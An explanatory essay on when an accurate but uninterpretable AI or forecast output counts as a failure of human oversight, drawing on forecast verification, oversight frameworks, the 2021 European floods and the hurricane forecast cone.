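# When an accurate AI output that its overseers cannot interpret is an oversight failure

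## What makes an output accurate, usable and overseen

An AI system is under human oversight when a person or body, the overseer, is responsible for accepting, rejecting or acting on its outputs. An output can be correct even though the overseer cannot tell what it means, how certain it is, or what to do about it. Weather forecasters worked on this problem long before AI researchers did, and much of the vocabulary for it comes from them.

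Dublin is getting an AI system, built on a decade of city council data, that will give flood alerts up to 21 hours ahead, according to The Irish Times' *The most valuable thing we can give people is time* (2026). Suppose a similar system puts the chance of a flood at a riverside warehouse the next morning at 30%, and the estimate is sound. A staff member tells the warehouse manager only that "flooding is unlikely". This is true, since 30% is below even odds, but the manager goes home and leaves the flood barriers in the storeroom. The forecast was accurate and came in time, but the manager could not tell from the message that the barriers were worth putting up.

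"Unlikely" is a verbal probability, a chance given in words instead of a number. Understanding what made the 30% accurate helps explain exactly what the manager lost when the number disappeared.

### Accuracy, calibration and discrimination

A yes-or-no output is accurate if it matches what happened or a known answer. But a poor system can still get most answers right. The World Meteorological Organization's online guide to checking forecasts, *WWRP/WGNE Joint Working Group on Forecast Verification Research*, gives an invented example in which a year of rain forecasts was right on 304 of 365 days, or 83%. It rained on only 105 days that year, so a forecaster who wrote "no rain" every morning would have been right 71% of the time, even though the forecasts would have been useless.

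A single outcome cannot prove a 30% forecast right or wrong, so probabilities have to be judged as a set. Forecasts are calibrated when, for example, events given a 30% chance happen about 30% of the time. They discriminate when they give higher chances to cases where the event happens than to cases where it does not. They must do both to count as accurate.

Take 100 stormy days on which the warehouse floods 10 times. The base rate, meaning how common an event is before anyone takes a forecast or test into account, is 10%. Three forecasters cover the same 100 days:

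- A flat forecast gives 10% every day. It is perfectly calibrated, and it cannot tell one day from another.
- A sorted forecast gives 30% on 20 of the days, six of which bring floods, and 5% on the other 80, which bring four. It is calibrated and it discriminates.
- An inflated forecast picks out the same 20 days but gives them 90%, and gives the other 80 days 60%. It ranks the days exactly as the sorted forecast does, and its numbers are far too high.

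(Counts such as "six of the 20 days" are natural frequencies: risk stated as numbers of cases from one group.)

A measure based only on ranking gives the sorted and the inflated forecast the same score. Glahn (2004) called this a major deficiency of the relative operating characteristic (ROC), a popular measure built from hit rates and false alarm rates. The deficiency matters because anyone deciding whether a risk is high enough to act on needs to know its size as well as its rank.

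### Consistency, quality and value

In *What is a good forecast?* (1993), Allan Murphy distinguished three ways in which a forecast can be good. Consistency is agreement between the forecast and the forecaster's own best judgement. Quality, which includes calibration and discrimination, is agreement between forecasts and events. Value is the benefit decision makers get from using the forecast.

The warehouse forecast failed on consistency because the best estimate was 30% and the message sent from the office left it out. Murphy, whom Brown quotes in *Verification of Precipitation Forecasts*, called ignoring uncertainty "an extreme form of inconsistency" and held that it usually does the greatest possible damage to both quality and value. Outsiders often miss this fault because they see the forecast but not the judgement behind it. Brooks and Doswell (1996) had to leave consistency out of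 their verification study.

A forecast's quality can also differ from its value. WMO's example is a forecast of clear skies over the Sahara in the dry season, which is almost always right but almost never useful. Conversely, a detailed model might predict isolated thunderstorms in the right region but over the wrong towns. The model would lose points on most standard scores, yet a forecaster could use it to write a good public forecast. Murphy reported that the relationship between quality and value is nonlinear and may not always run in the same direction, so a forecast can improve on one measure of quality while becoming less valuable.

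AI weather models have not removed the problem. *Extreme Weather Bench* (2026), a benchmark for AI and conventional models, tests consistency and quality but not value, which it says is often overlooked because many people assume it comes with quality. Raeth and Ludwig (2025) tested that assumption in *Forecast Skill Is Not Decision Skill*. They ran a conventional model from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) and a machine-learning model through simulated decisions about protecting crops from frost, protecting the public from heat and promising wind power to the grid. Better forecast scores did not reliably lead to better decisions, and the ranking of the two models could change even between tasks that looked alike.

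Raeth and Ludwig found no published costs for these decisions and had to make up plausible ones, so their results do not show which model a real farmer should buy. Their simulated decision makers read every forecast perfectly and always chose the action with the lowest expected cost. The gap between quality and value therefore appears even without human misreading, which would add to it.

### The cost-loss rule

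Forecasters measure the value of a forecast with a simple decision model, which Palmer and Richardson (2014) explain in *Decisions, decisions…!*. A user can pay a cost C for protection or risk a loss L. If the chance of the event is p, the average loss without protection is p × L. Protection is worth buying when p × L is greater than C, which means when p is greater than C/L. The model assumes that protection works and that someone can put a number on the loss, which is harder when the loss includes human suffering.

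If the barriers cost 10,000 to put up and a flood would cost 100,000, the manager should act whenever the chance of a flood is above 10%. At an accurate 30%, the expected loss from doing nothing is 30,000, while protection costs 10,000, so a manager who hears "unlikely" and goes home is 20,000 worse off on average. At 5%, going home would be right. Because "unlikely" could describe either figure, the manager can't tell from the word alone whether the chance is above the threshold.

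Over the 100 stormy days the costs add up as follows.

| Forecast | What the manager does | Protection | Flood losses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat: 10% every day | Protects every day | 1,000,000 | 0 | 1,000,000 |
| Inflated: 90% or 60% | Protects every day | 1,000,000 | 0 | 1,000,000 |
| Sorted: 30% or 5% | Protects on 20 days | 200,000 | 400,000 | 600,000 |
| Sorted, but always worded "unlikely" | Never protects | 0 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
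| Perfect foresight | Protects on the 10 flood days | 100,000 | 0 | 100,000 |

(With the flat forecast the manager sits exactly on the threshold, and never protecting would cost the same.)

Palmer and Richardson measure value on a scale from 0, for a user who knows only the base rate, to 1, for a user with perfect foresight. The sorted forecast saves 400,000 of a possible 900,000, so it scores 0.44. When it is reported only as "unlikely", it scores 0, although the model behind it is just as accurate. An output is usable if it leads its overseer to better decisions, in the time they have, than they would make without it, so the sorted forecast is usable when given as a number but not when reduced to "unlikely".

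A better word would not solve the problem for everyone either. A neighbour whose barriers cost 50,000 has a threshold of 50% and should do nothing at 30%. A yes-or-no flood forecast has the same weakness, because it builds in one threshold for all users. Palmer and Richardson show this with ECMWF forecasts of rain over Europe in the summer of 2014. The centre's single best-guess forecast was no more useful than the base rate to users whose protection was very cheap or very expensive relative to their loss. Its ensemble, which runs a model many times to estimate a probability, was valuable to a much wider range of users.

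The same arithmetic can determine when a person should review an AI output. If a review costs a fifth of the loss it would prevent, it is worthwhile whenever the chance of that loss is above 20%. An error in the estimated probability does harm when it moves the estimate across that threshold. *Every pooling rule has its world* (2026) applies this rule to formulas that combine several probability estimates into one. In one of its settings, with reviews at a fifth of the loss, ordinary and geometric averaging both led to higher costs than necessary. In one instance the cost was 0.182 of the loss, when the lowest attainable was 0.165. When a review cost half the loss, the four formulas compared led to the same decisions, so the difference disappeared.

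### Understanding the model, interpreting the output, checking the output

People who say they "don't understand the AI" can mean different things. They may not know how the model's parts turn inputs into outputs. They may be unable to interpret an output, that is, to say correctly what it asserts and how certain it is. Or they may be unable to check it, that is, to tell by examining it whether it is right. An output is interpretable if its overseer can interpret it, even if nobody knows how the model works, and legible if its overseer can check it.

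Each ability can exist without the others. The warehouse manager can read "30% chance of flooding by 8 a.m." correctly without knowing how a neural network arrived at it. The manager cannot check the figure, because only a long run of forecasts can show calibration. The engineer who built the network may know every layer and be no better able to tell whether tomorrow's figure is right. A clerk can check a computer's factors of a large number by multiplying them together, without knowing how the computer found them.

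Writers on oversight disagree about how much an overseer needs to know about a system's inner workings. *Progress in sepsis prediction models*, a 2026 review of systems that warn of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, holds that clinicians can use them safely without knowing in detail how they are built. It says clinicians do need to know that ranking patients differs from estimating their absolute risk, that every alert threshold trades missed cases against false alarms, and that some false alarms are inevitable. In *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, Manheim and Homewood (2025) require more of an overseer, who generally has to know the system's design and components, its inputs and outputs, and how it responds to different kinds of change.

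Much of this disagreement goes away once the overseer's job is clear. A doctor deciding about one patient may need only an accurate risk estimate. Someone in the hospital also has to notice when the system starts to go wrong, and no single output will show that.

Whether an output is interpretable depends on who reads it. For *Clinician perspectives and recommendations regarding design of clinical prediction models*, Blythe, Naicker and colleagues (2024) interviewed eight nurses and seven doctors at two Brisbane hospitals that used an automated warning score for deteriorating patients. The software turns vital signs into a number from 0 to 8 or more. Doctors found the number arbitrary and would have preferred the probability of a specific event, such as heart or breathing failure. Nurses were less keen on probabilities and wanted to know what to do at each score. One nurse consultant doubted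 that many clinicians think in probabilities. Fifteen interviews cannot show how often a score misleads clinicians, but they suggest that no single format suits every overseer.

*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence for Early Sepsis Prediction Using Dynamic Clinical Data*, a systematic review, also concludes that successful prediction does not automatically benefit patients. Much of the benefit depends on who receives an alert, how they interpret it and what they do next, and the reviewed studies addressed these questions inconsistently.

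Asking actual overseers what an output asserts looks safer than having experts rate in advance how interpretable it is. *LLM Forensic Evaluation* (Nias, Aryal and colleagues, 2026) used ratings close to these. Raters scored 240 language-model answers, with prompts drawn largely from maritime and military decisions, on how a human decision maker would probably take them. Agreement between raters ranged from 0.04 to 0.23 on a standard measure where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance, and it was lowest on how uncertain an answer seemed. The figures are shaky because few raters scored the same items, and pairs who shared at least five items agreed much better about uncertainty.

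### Conditions for effective oversight

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, asked what an overseer needs, with an eye to the European Union's AI Act and its demand for effective oversight of high-risk systems. They start from the purpose of oversight, which they take to be mainly the reduction of risk, and arrive at four conditions:

- **Causal power:** the overseer can make a real difference to the system or its effects. A stop button that does not work gives none.
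- **Epistemic access:** the overseer has sufficient knowledge of their decision situation.
- **Self-control:** the overseer can choose a course of action and carry it out, which exhaustion or boredom may prevent.
- **Fitting intentions:** the overseer wants to do the job properly.

The warehouse manager has barriers that work, is awake and sober, and wants a dry warehouse, but lacks epistemic access. Sterz and colleagues use this term for an overseer's understanding of what the system is doing, what the risks are, which interventions exist and what each would lead to. An overseer can be unsure or ignorant about a good deal and still know enough to reduce the risk.

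Making inputs and outputs interpretable is one way to improve epistemic access, and Sterz and colleagues list it separately from making the system itself understandable. Time pressure reduces epistemic access, because an overseer with a few seconds to respond to a warning may not take in what it means. Automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on what an automated system suggests, also reduces it. This bias is especially likely with systems that perform well, because it is then reasonable for people to turn their attention elsewhere, so a system's accuracy can weaken the oversight of it.

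Sterz and colleagues also argue that causal power, epistemic access and self-control together amount to moral responsibility. It follows that a person who cannot understand an output is not morally responsible for its consequences, even if their job description makes them responsible. Some experimental evidence fits this view. In *Don't blame me* (2026), people who oversaw a drone without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and its crash than people who had a choice.

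Later work addresses oversight in practice. Manheim and Homewood distinguish control, which operates before or during a system's use to prevent failures, from oversight, which mostly reviews and corrects afterwards or sets policy. They treat the ability to detect failures as the basic requirement of oversight. They point out that adding reviewers can catch one reviewer's slips but cannot make up for a lack of understanding. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), which draws on co-design workshops, adds principles of good job design and advice for the people who build the screens overseers use.

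In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) write that monitoring requires the right information to be available and the overseer to detect it and interpret it correctly. Separating these requirements makes it easier to find the fault in a particular case. If the 30% never left the forecasting office, it was unavailable. If it stood in small type on page four of a bulletin, the manager may not have detected it. If the manager saw "30%" and took it to mean "safe", interpretation failed. Intervention also requires that the overseer is able to act and that a workable action exists.

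The same framework divides oversight into several layers. Some people monitor individual outputs as they appear, some look for faults in the system over weeks or months, and others enforce rules and contracts. A manager who cannot judge tonight's forecast might reasonably rely on an engineer who compares each year's forecasts with the floods that occurred. This works only if each person knows their part. When Gaube and colleagues applied their framework to a hiring system, they found two official overseers and a risk that neither would take responsibility.

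### A working test of oversight failure

These frameworks describe good oversight. They do not give a short rule for deciding when an accurate but uninterpretable output counts as a failure of it. The test applied from here on borrows from them, though none of them states it. Oversight fails when all of the following are true:

1. Someone is responsible for the output.
2. They cannot interpret or check it in the time they have.
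3. No independent check takes their place.

Accuracy is deliberately missing from the list because an overseer who cannot interpret an output will treat a wrong one the same way as a right one. Any good outcome is then due to the model rather than the oversight.

"Responsible" here means having the duty to accept, reject or act on the output. It cannot mean moral responsibility in the sense of Sterz and colleagues, because the test would then exclude people without epistemic access, and they are the people it is meant for. Without an assigned duty, there is no oversight to fail. A commuter in Cork who misreads the Dublin alert has only misunderstood a forecast. If a dangerous system has no overseer, the fault is the lack of one, which clearer outputs will not fix.

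Whether an overseer needs to interpret an output or check it depends on the job. The warehouse manager only has to interpret the forecast, since nobody can check a single probability before the event. A programmer approving AI-written code has to be able to find out whether it works. Suppose the manager reads "30%", knows that the threshold is 10%, has all day, and leaves the barriers in the storeroom to save trouble. The manager was well informed and made a bad decision, which no rewording of the forecast would have prevented. The time limit matters because an overseer may be able to interpret a 40-page technical bulletin over a weekend but not in ten minutes.

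An independent check can make it unnecessary for the overseer to understand the output in a given case. Manheim and Homewood note that a car's fuel injection controls work too fast for any driver to follow, so engineers set strict limits in advance. They also observe that nobody can meaningfully supervise a language model's changes to complex software in real time, but that tests or formal guarantees can cover the result. Similarly, the warehouse could have barriers that rise automatically whenever the estimate passes 10%, and an engineer who regularly compares the estimates with the record of floods. The manager could then misread every alert without the warehouse flooding.

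An independent check has to rest on something other than the system's own assurance that it is right. A good track record can qualify if somebody else keeps it, but only for the kinds of case it contains. WMO warns that pooling many forecasts can hide differences in performance and skew the results towards the most common conditions, such as days with no severe weather. Ten mild years of good forecasts are weak evidence of how well a system will forecast an exceptional storm. A mechanical check of each output avoids this weakness. Whether it can replace a person who understands the output is a harder question, which computer-checked proofs raise most clearly.

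## Weather warnings: the European floods of July 2021 and the hurricane forecast cone

In July 2021 a slow-moving storm dropped about 200 mm of rain in two days on the hills around the borders of Germany, Belgium and Luxembourg. The floods killed more than 200 people, 135 of them in the valley of the Ahr, a small German tributary of the Rhine. Weather models had indicated extreme rain days in advance. Busker, Rodriguez Castro and colleagues interviewed 14 forecasting and crisis-management experts from the region for *Comparing flood forecasting and early warning systems in northwestern Europe* (2026). One expert said, "Forecasts are no longer the problem, the problem is to act."

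That is a fair description of what happened in Luxembourg. On the Ahr, the forecasts were part of the problem too.

### Luxembourg: a very strong signal and a yellow alert

ECMWF's ensemble has 51 runs, and the share that exceed a given amount of rain serves as the probability of exceeding it. ECMWF also compares the whole set of runs with what its model normally produces to calculate the Extreme Forecast Index. A value of 0.5 is a moderate signal of extreme weather, and 0.8 is a very strong one. Da Costa, Ebert and colleagues (2026) calculated the index for Luxembourg in *Signals without action*. It passed 0.5 by 9 July and reached 0.8 by 11 July, three days before the worst of the rain. The first official rain alert, issued on 13 July, was yellow and stayed yellow until the next morning.

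Luxembourg's national weather service, MeteoLux, looked at the ensemble forecasts but could not act on them under its rules. It set alerts by comparing a single forecast for one station, Findel airport, with fixed rainfall thresholds. A red alert required 80 mm in 24 hours or 45 mm in six, and the forecasts for Findel stayed below both. On 14 July the station measured 74.2 mm in 12 hours, more than on any other day since 1947, and the alert stayed orange. Godbrange, 12 km away, had 105.8 mm in 24 hours, the highest daily total on record in the country, but its readings did not count under the emergency plan. The official documents did not make clear whether the thresholds applied to forecast or measured rain.

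Da Costa and colleagues describe such a system in their Waterdrop Model. A signal can lead to an official warning only if it comes from a recognised source, crosses a set threshold and falls within the mandate of someone authorised to act. The Extreme Forecast Index was not a recognised source and had no set threshold, so a value of 0.8 had the same official consequences as a value of zero.

On the evening of 13 July, the presenter of Luxembourg's national television news said that foreign weather services were talking about 100 litres of rain per square metre (100 mm), and that the country's warning level was still only yellow. Yellow meant less than 51 mm in 24 hours.

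Flood alerts came later still, because the water agency based them on river levels it had already measured. Several rivers were flooding by the time it declared a red alert, late in the afternoon of 14 July. A red alert did not automatically start a national response. The crisis office had to assess the situation and the prime minister had to decide whether to act. The crisis unit first met at midnight, which Da Costa and colleagues count as more than six hours after the red alert. The floods damaged more than 6,500 homes.

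The forecasters at MeteoLux could interpret the ensemble. In Sterz and colleagues' terms, they had epistemic access but lacked causal power. The mayors and crisis officials further along the chain worked from colours and from bulletins that gave a single forecast. Nobody can work out from "yellow" that an ensemble has produced a very strong signal of extreme rain, just as the warehouse manager could not work out 30% from "unlikely". Oversight failed at this point in the chain because these officials were responsible for acting but could not interpret or check the forecast behind the colour, and no independent check made up for that.

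Da Costa and colleagues worked from public records and the government's internal review, since Luxembourg never commissioned an independent one. Their reconstruction is therefore better evidence of which rules applied than of what individual officials understood.

### The Ahr: good rain forecasts and a flood forecast three metres too low

The record for the Ahr comes from *Meteorological and Hydrological Data as a Basis for Issuing Flood Warnings* (Reinert, Klopries and Schüttrumpf, 2025), the local messages collected for *Performance of the flood warning system in Germany in July 2021* (Thieken, Bubeck and colleagues, 2023), and *European Flood Awareness System* (Landtag Rheinland-Pfalz, 2022), a state government's answer to a parliamentary question. In the table, a 20-year flood is one that a river reaches on average once every 20 years.

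| Local time | Sender | Message |
|---|---|---|
| 10 July, 11:35 | European Flood Awareness System | For the Rhine: 50% chance of passing the 5-year level, 22% chance of passing the 20-year level |
| 11 July, 11:00 | German weather service | More than 100 mm of rain in 24 hours in places |
| 12 July, 10:20 | German weather service | Up to 200 mm in places, location still very uncertain |
| 13 July, 09:40 | German weather service | Highest warning level: 80 to 180 mm in 48 hours |
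| 13 July, early afternoon | State flood centre | Ahr expected to pass the 2-year level within 24 hours |
| 14 July, 11:17 | State flood centre | Ahr expected to pass the 20-year level |
| 14 July, 17:17 | State flood centre | Ahr expected to pass the 50-year level, the top of the scale |
| 14 July, 19:35 | Ahrweiler district | Water above 5 m; keep out of cellars, clear drains |
| 14 July, 23:09 | Ahrweiler district | State of emergency; people within 50 m of the river should leave |

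The rain forecasts were good for the region as a whole. Reinert and colleagues report that the ensemble's middle estimate for the two days reached 107 mm, against an average of 120 mm at stations in the worst-hit areas. The forecasts were less accurate for the Ahr alone. The 20 mm and 35 mm forecast for 11 and 12 July did not fall, and at most 22 mm fell of the 70 mm forecast for 13 July. For the day of the flood, forecasters had said that more than 100 mm was possible, and up to 121 mm fell.

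The river forecast was much worse. The state flood centre expected the water at Altenahr, halfway down the valley, to peak at about 7 m, but it rose to about 10 m. The previous highest measured level there was 3.71 m, in 2016. The statistics did not include the great floods of 1804 and 1910. During the flood, five of the eight gauges along the Ahr failed. By Reinert and colleagues' times, the river passed the 50-year level at 16:30, and the forecast that it would do so came about 45 minutes later.

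The European Flood Awareness System, which sends notices to national and regional flood centres, features prominently in many accounts of the disaster. Its notice of 10 July was for the Rhine itself, although press reports after the flood presented it as an early warning for the whole Rhine basin. None of the ten notices that Rhineland-Palatinate received between 7 and 14 July named the Ahr. The system concentrated on large rivers and used data from only five gauges in the state, all with catchments of more than 1,000 km², whereas the Ahr's catchment above Altenahr measures 746 km².

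The closest thing to a European warning for the Ahr was a flash-flood notice on 13 July for the Trier and Koblenz region, which includes the valley. It gave a date for the earliest peak and the share of the area susceptible to landslides (21% high, 44% moderate). It did not name a river or give a water level or a probability of flooding, and it is hard to see what an official could have decided from it. The state government had an interest in showing that its agency had missed nothing, but it reprinted the flood notices in full, so readers can check them.

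The Ahr flood is therefore an imperfect example of people failing to understand an accurate output. Even so, the river had never reached 4 m since measurements began, so a forecast of 5 m or 7 m should have been alarming, but it did not lead to an evacuation in time. State forecasters later said that civil protection had prepared for a 100-year flood of 4 to 5 m. In most German states, emergencies are declared by the elected head of the district, who needs no training in disaster management. Thieken and colleagues think that the authorities, like residents, probably underestimated the flood.

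In Saxony, a flood forecast above the highest warning level automatically triggers a state of emergency. Like the warehouse barriers that rise by themselves, this rule doesn't require an official to picture what the number means, although it still depends on the forecast. Under such a rule, the emergency on the Ahr could have begun at 17:17 instead of 23:09.

### Warnings that never arrived and warnings that people misjudged

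Marshall Shepherd, a former president of the American Meteorological Society, asked in an interview with WUSF (2023), a Florida public broadcaster, whether a perfect forecast is a good one if people never got it or misunderstood it. Murphy would have said that such a forecast has quality but no value. Anyone trying to repair a warning system, though, needs to know whether people never got the forecast or got it and misunderstood it.

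In the Geul valley in the Netherlands, 75% of people whose homes flooded had received no warning. In Luxembourg, an alert scheduled for the government's phone app never went out because a security certificate had expired. The country's fire and rescue service texted local decision makers, but the message didn't include the word "alert", and the service sent no second message when the flood alert turned red.

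Thieken and colleagues surveyed 1,315 residents of the two worst-hit German states between August and October 2021. They found that 35% of respondents in North Rhine-Westphalia and 29% in Rhineland-Palatinate had received no warning. Of those who had been warned, 85% did not expect very severe flooding. Busker and colleagues repeat this figure without the word "very", which makes it sound worse than it was. The 85% are everyone who chose 1 to 4 on a six-point scale, where 1 meant rain that would cause no problem and 6 meant widespread flooding with danger to life, and only 29% chose 1 or 2.

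Taken together, these results suggest that of every 100 respondents, roughly 33 received no warning, 57 received one but did not expect very severe flooding, and 10 received one and did expect it. If the same warnings had reached everyone and had the same effect, the last group would have grown only from 10 to 15, so better delivery alone would have left most people unprepared for how severe the flooding would be.

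Many of those warned could not tell from the warning how bad the flood would be. Distrust played little part, since nearly half found the warning highly credible and about 9% did not believe it. For example, the message that Ahrweiler district sent at 19:35 gave a level of 5 m, well above the 100-year flood of about 3.7 m, but its advice suited an ordinary flood: keep out of cellars and underground car parks, do not drive on flooded roads, and clear the drains. Within an hour, houses in Altenahr were half under water. Helicopters later rescued more than 330 people from roofs and trees.

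The researchers recruited largely through Facebook, few very old people took part although the elderly were heavily over-represented among the dead, and respondents were recalling their expectations after the event. Earlier floods lend the findings some support, since several German flash floods since 2002 produced similar shares of people who received no warning and of people who did not know what to do.

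Governments have since focused mainly on how warnings are delivered. All four countries can now send an alert to every mobile phone in an area, and people don't need an app to receive it. Such a system does not help if officials decide to use it too late. Da Costa and colleagues note that Spain's system worked during the Valencia floods of 2024, but the alerts went out when there was little time left to act on them.

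Flood maps also misled people. According to Busker and colleagues, about half of the flood deaths in North Rhine-Westphalia and three-quarters of those in Rhineland-Palatinate happened outside the official flood hazard zones. In Wallonia, the French-speaking south of Belgium, water reached the second floor of houses in areas that were green or blank on the official maps. Many residents had assumed that the danger ended at the edge of the coloured area. Americans often make the same mistake with the hurricane forecast cone.

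### How the hurricane cone works

When a hurricane approaches, the US National Hurricane Center publishes a map on which a white cone widens along the storm's expected track. The cone shows where the centre of the storm will probably go over the next five days. Forecasters build it in three steps:

1. They mark the forecast position of the centre at set times, such as 12, 24 and 36 hours ahead.
2. Around each position they draw a circle just large enough to contain two-thirds of the centre's official forecast errors for that lead time over the previous five years.
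3. They draw an outline around all the circles.

For Atlantic storms in 2026, the circles have a radius of 39 nautical miles (72 km) at 24 hours, 95 (176 km) at 72 hours and 200 (370 km) at 120 hours. The radius depends on past forecast errors, not on the current storm, so an erratic storm gets the same circles as one that is easy to predict. At any given hour, the storm's centre should be outside its circle about one time in three. The cone also does not show the storm's size or where wind, rain and storm surge will do damage.

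Some people believe that places outside the hurricane forecast cone are safe, as Jones (2024) notes in *cone of uncertainty graphic to feature more information*. Alberto Cairo, a specialist in data visualisation, told MIT Technology Review that people mistake the cone for the area under threat and its edges for the size the storm will reach. Few realise that it covers only two-thirds of cases, a detail given in the documentation but not on the map. PreventionWeb describes a study of residents in which better-educated people were more likely to misread some parts of the graphic.

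Improvements in forecasting can make this misreading more dangerous. Track errors have been falling, so the Atlantic cone for 2026 is about 4% to 8% smaller than the one for 2025. Someone who mistakes the cone for the danger zone will think the danger zone has shrunk, even though storms are no smaller.

The cone is as accurate as its definition requires, as long as future errors resemble past ones, but many people cannot correctly say what it means. Most of them are residents deciding for their own households, so their misreadings are not oversight failures. The same misreading by a county emergency manager responsible for ordering an evacuation would be an oversight failure, unless somebody else checked the decision.

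### What happened when researchers redesigned it

Researchers at Colorado State University asked students whether they would evacuate a town on a map, as Medical Xpress (2021) reported. When the map showed the forecast cone, most chose to evacuate a town just inside its edge and few chose to evacuate one just outside, although the risk in the two places would be almost the same. When the map instead showed moving dots tracing possible paths of the storm, the share who chose to evacuate fell gradually with distance, which is much closer to how the risk changes. The students had little experience of hurricanes and nothing at stake, so although the experiment is good evidence of how people read the edge of a shape, it is weak evidence of who would leave home.

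Other redesigns have done less well. In *Beautiful Visualizations Slain by Ugly Facts*, Millet, Cairo and colleagues (2020) studied the most common misconceptions about the cone, then designed two alternatives that they expected to be more attractive. The alternatives did not work as well as they had hoped.

The Hurricane Center's own redesign adds colours for inland areas under a watch or a warning, where older versions marked only the coast. (A watch goes out about 48 hours before dangerous conditions could begin, and the more urgent warning about 36 hours before.) Florida State University's *FSU study finds new hurricane graphic helps people identify watch areas* (2026) describes a test of the new map against the old one with people in Florida and Georgia. Those who saw the new map were better at identifying areas under a watch, but not areas under a warning. The new map did not change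 their sense of the risk or their intention to protect themselves.

An unchanged sense of risk is a problem only for people who had underestimated the risk, since someone far from the storm has no reason to worry more. But the result shows that a graphic can become easier to interpret without becoming more usable. Elizabeth Ray, who led the study, also told Florida State University that people often mistake a wider cone for a bigger storm, and that this belief seems hard to change even with a new graphic.

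The version with inland colours became standard in 2026, after two seasons as an experiment. The National Hurricane Center cites strong support from users and recommendations from social scientists. The new map also uses a single shading for all five days. The older one used white for some days and dots for others, and some people thought the dots marked heavy rain or some other hazard.

Another experimental cone appeared in 2026. It uses ellipses instead of circles because forecast errors along a storm's track can differ in size from errors to the left or right. It also covers 90% of past errors instead of two-thirds, so the storm's centre should be outside each ellipse only one time in ten. That should help people who think nothing can happen outside the cone. But if Ray is right about wider cones, it could also lead people to think the storm is bigger than it is.

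### Impacts and instructions

Researchers who study warnings mostly agree that a good warning should describe the expected impact, tell people what to do, and use a small number of consistent levels. The evidence for these recommendations is uneven.

An impact-based warning describes what the weather will do, such as which streets will flood and how deeply, as well as how much rain will fall. Many of the experts whom Busker and colleagues interviewed stressed that emergency crews need this detail. Firefighters need to know whether the water will reach the hospital, and they can't tell that from a forecast of 150 mm of rain. Only about 30% of Europe's national weather and water services use models of impacts. Among the regions that Busker and colleagues compared, only Flanders routinely produces maps of expected flooding, and even there the maps are not used to set the official warning level.

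Models can now produce detailed flood maps fast enough for warnings. After the Ahr flood, researchers used a model on a graphics processor to map it in detail in 14 minutes. But such a map can only be as good as the river forecast it uses, and one based on a forecast three metres too low would have left out many of the houses that flooded.

Some studies have found that people take more protective action when a warning describes impacts, and more still when it includes advice. But a review that Thieken and colleagues cite found inconsistent results for impact-based warnings in general. German residents prefer maps to other kinds of warning information and expect a larger flood when shown a map, but it is unclear whether maps lead them to protect themselves better. The case for impact-based warnings is stronger for emergency services, who say they lack information about impacts, than for the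 public.

The case for including instructions is easier to make, since 46% of the Germans who received a warning in 2021 did not know how to protect themselves. But in Thieken and colleagues' analysis, each step towards a more informative message was associated with a gain of only about 0.1 points on a six-point scale of knowing what to do, compared with 0.5 points for having experienced one earlier flood and 1.5 for four or more. The content of a warning had no significant link to how much damage people thought they had prevented. This was a survey, not an experiment, and the instructions in 2021 were often wrong for a flood of that size, so the analysis may understate what good instructions can do.

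### Colours and levels

A colour is a quick way to tell people how serious a warning is, provided that they know what it stands for. Busker and colleagues found that neighbouring authorities use different scales for river floods:

| Rivers in | Levels | Highest level | What determines the level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rhineland-Palatinate | 6 | Dark purple | How rare the flood is |
| North Rhine-Westphalia | 4 | Red | Local damage |
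| Netherlands (main rivers) | 4 | Red | How rare the flood is |
| Flanders | 4 | Red | Distance from the water to the top of the dike |
| Wallonia | 3 | Red | Expert judgement |

Red can also stand for very different floods. At one gauge in Luxembourg, it begins at a level that the river reaches more often than once every five years. For small rivers in Dutch Limburg, the plan describes the highest level as "water nuisance". In some German states, red is the highest flood warning, but Germany's weather service has purple above red. In 2021 the service confused local officials by ending its warnings when the rain stopped, although the flooding continued.

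Even within one system, a colour can have several meanings. Under the Belgian weather service's guidelines, an orange rain warning may mean that orange amounts of rain are likely across much of a province, that red amounts are likely in a small part of it, or that red amounts have a 15% to 65% chance across much of it. These situations call for different preparations, particularly from someone who could protect themselves cheaply against large losses. The colour combines the rain's possible severity with its likelihood, and the person receiving the warning cannot separate the two.

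Research supports keeping warnings consistent, because contradictory warnings from several sources confuse both officials and the public. There is much less evidence for keeping the number of warning levels small, and several authorities have added levels since 2021. Rhineland-Palatinate added dark purple for floods beyond the 100-year level, and Luxembourg added purple for immediate danger. Thieken and colleagues see a possible benefit, because each level comes with its own instructions and an extra level could tell people what to do in a catastrophe. But the German weather service already had a purple level in 2021, and people did not connect it with a catastrophic flood. Busker and colleagues recommend finding out whether extra levels help before more countries add them.

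### Do probabilities help people act?

Reinert and colleagues conclude that warnings of extreme floods should rest mainly on potential risks and stated uncertainty rather than on a single forecast value. The cost-loss rule supports this conclusion because it cannot be applied without a probability. Under the same rule, a fixed cut-off can be a problem. The Dutch weather service calls a meeting of experts and affected organisations when the chance of an orange or red warning passes 60%, and can alert them earlier at 30%. Usually only a few runs of an ensemble predict a very rare disaster, so its probability may stay below either figure until shortly before it happens, even though evacuating a campsite could be worthwhile at 10%.

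Many local emergency services in Germany, Luxembourg and the Netherlands would rather have one number, such as a water level. The Rhineland-Palatinate forecasters ran into the same difficulty. In slides shown to their European colleagues in October 2021, they wrote that civil protection must be able to understand information about probability, and that local emergency plans did not yet use it. They also asked for clear, consistent messages and wanted everyone to accept early false alarms as good practice.

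These requests are compatible if the sender puts the forecast into a form that recipients can use. The Dutch water management centre now publishes tables giving the probability that a river will exceed each of several flow levels. A town that floods easily can look up a low level, a town behind a strong dike can look up a high one, and each can choose the probability at which it acts. The US map of possible storm-surge flooding instead shows the depth of water that has a 10% chance of being exceeded at each place. This sets a cautious threshold for readers, who only have to understand a depth.

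Evidence on whether probabilities make the public act is limited. The review found inconsistent results both for impact-based warnings and for stating uncertainty. The Colorado State experiment suggests that people can respond sensibly to a display of uncertainty that has no sharp edge, at least in an experimental setting.

### AI forecasts in the same warnings

AI is entering this field, for example in Dublin's planned flood alerts. Its role in the countries hit in 2021 was still hard to see five years later. In their 2026 comparison, Busker and colleagues name only conventional weather models and mention machine learning only as a way to produce flood maps faster. Forecasters often consult models from other agencies, so they may also use AI forecasts that the comparison does not mention.

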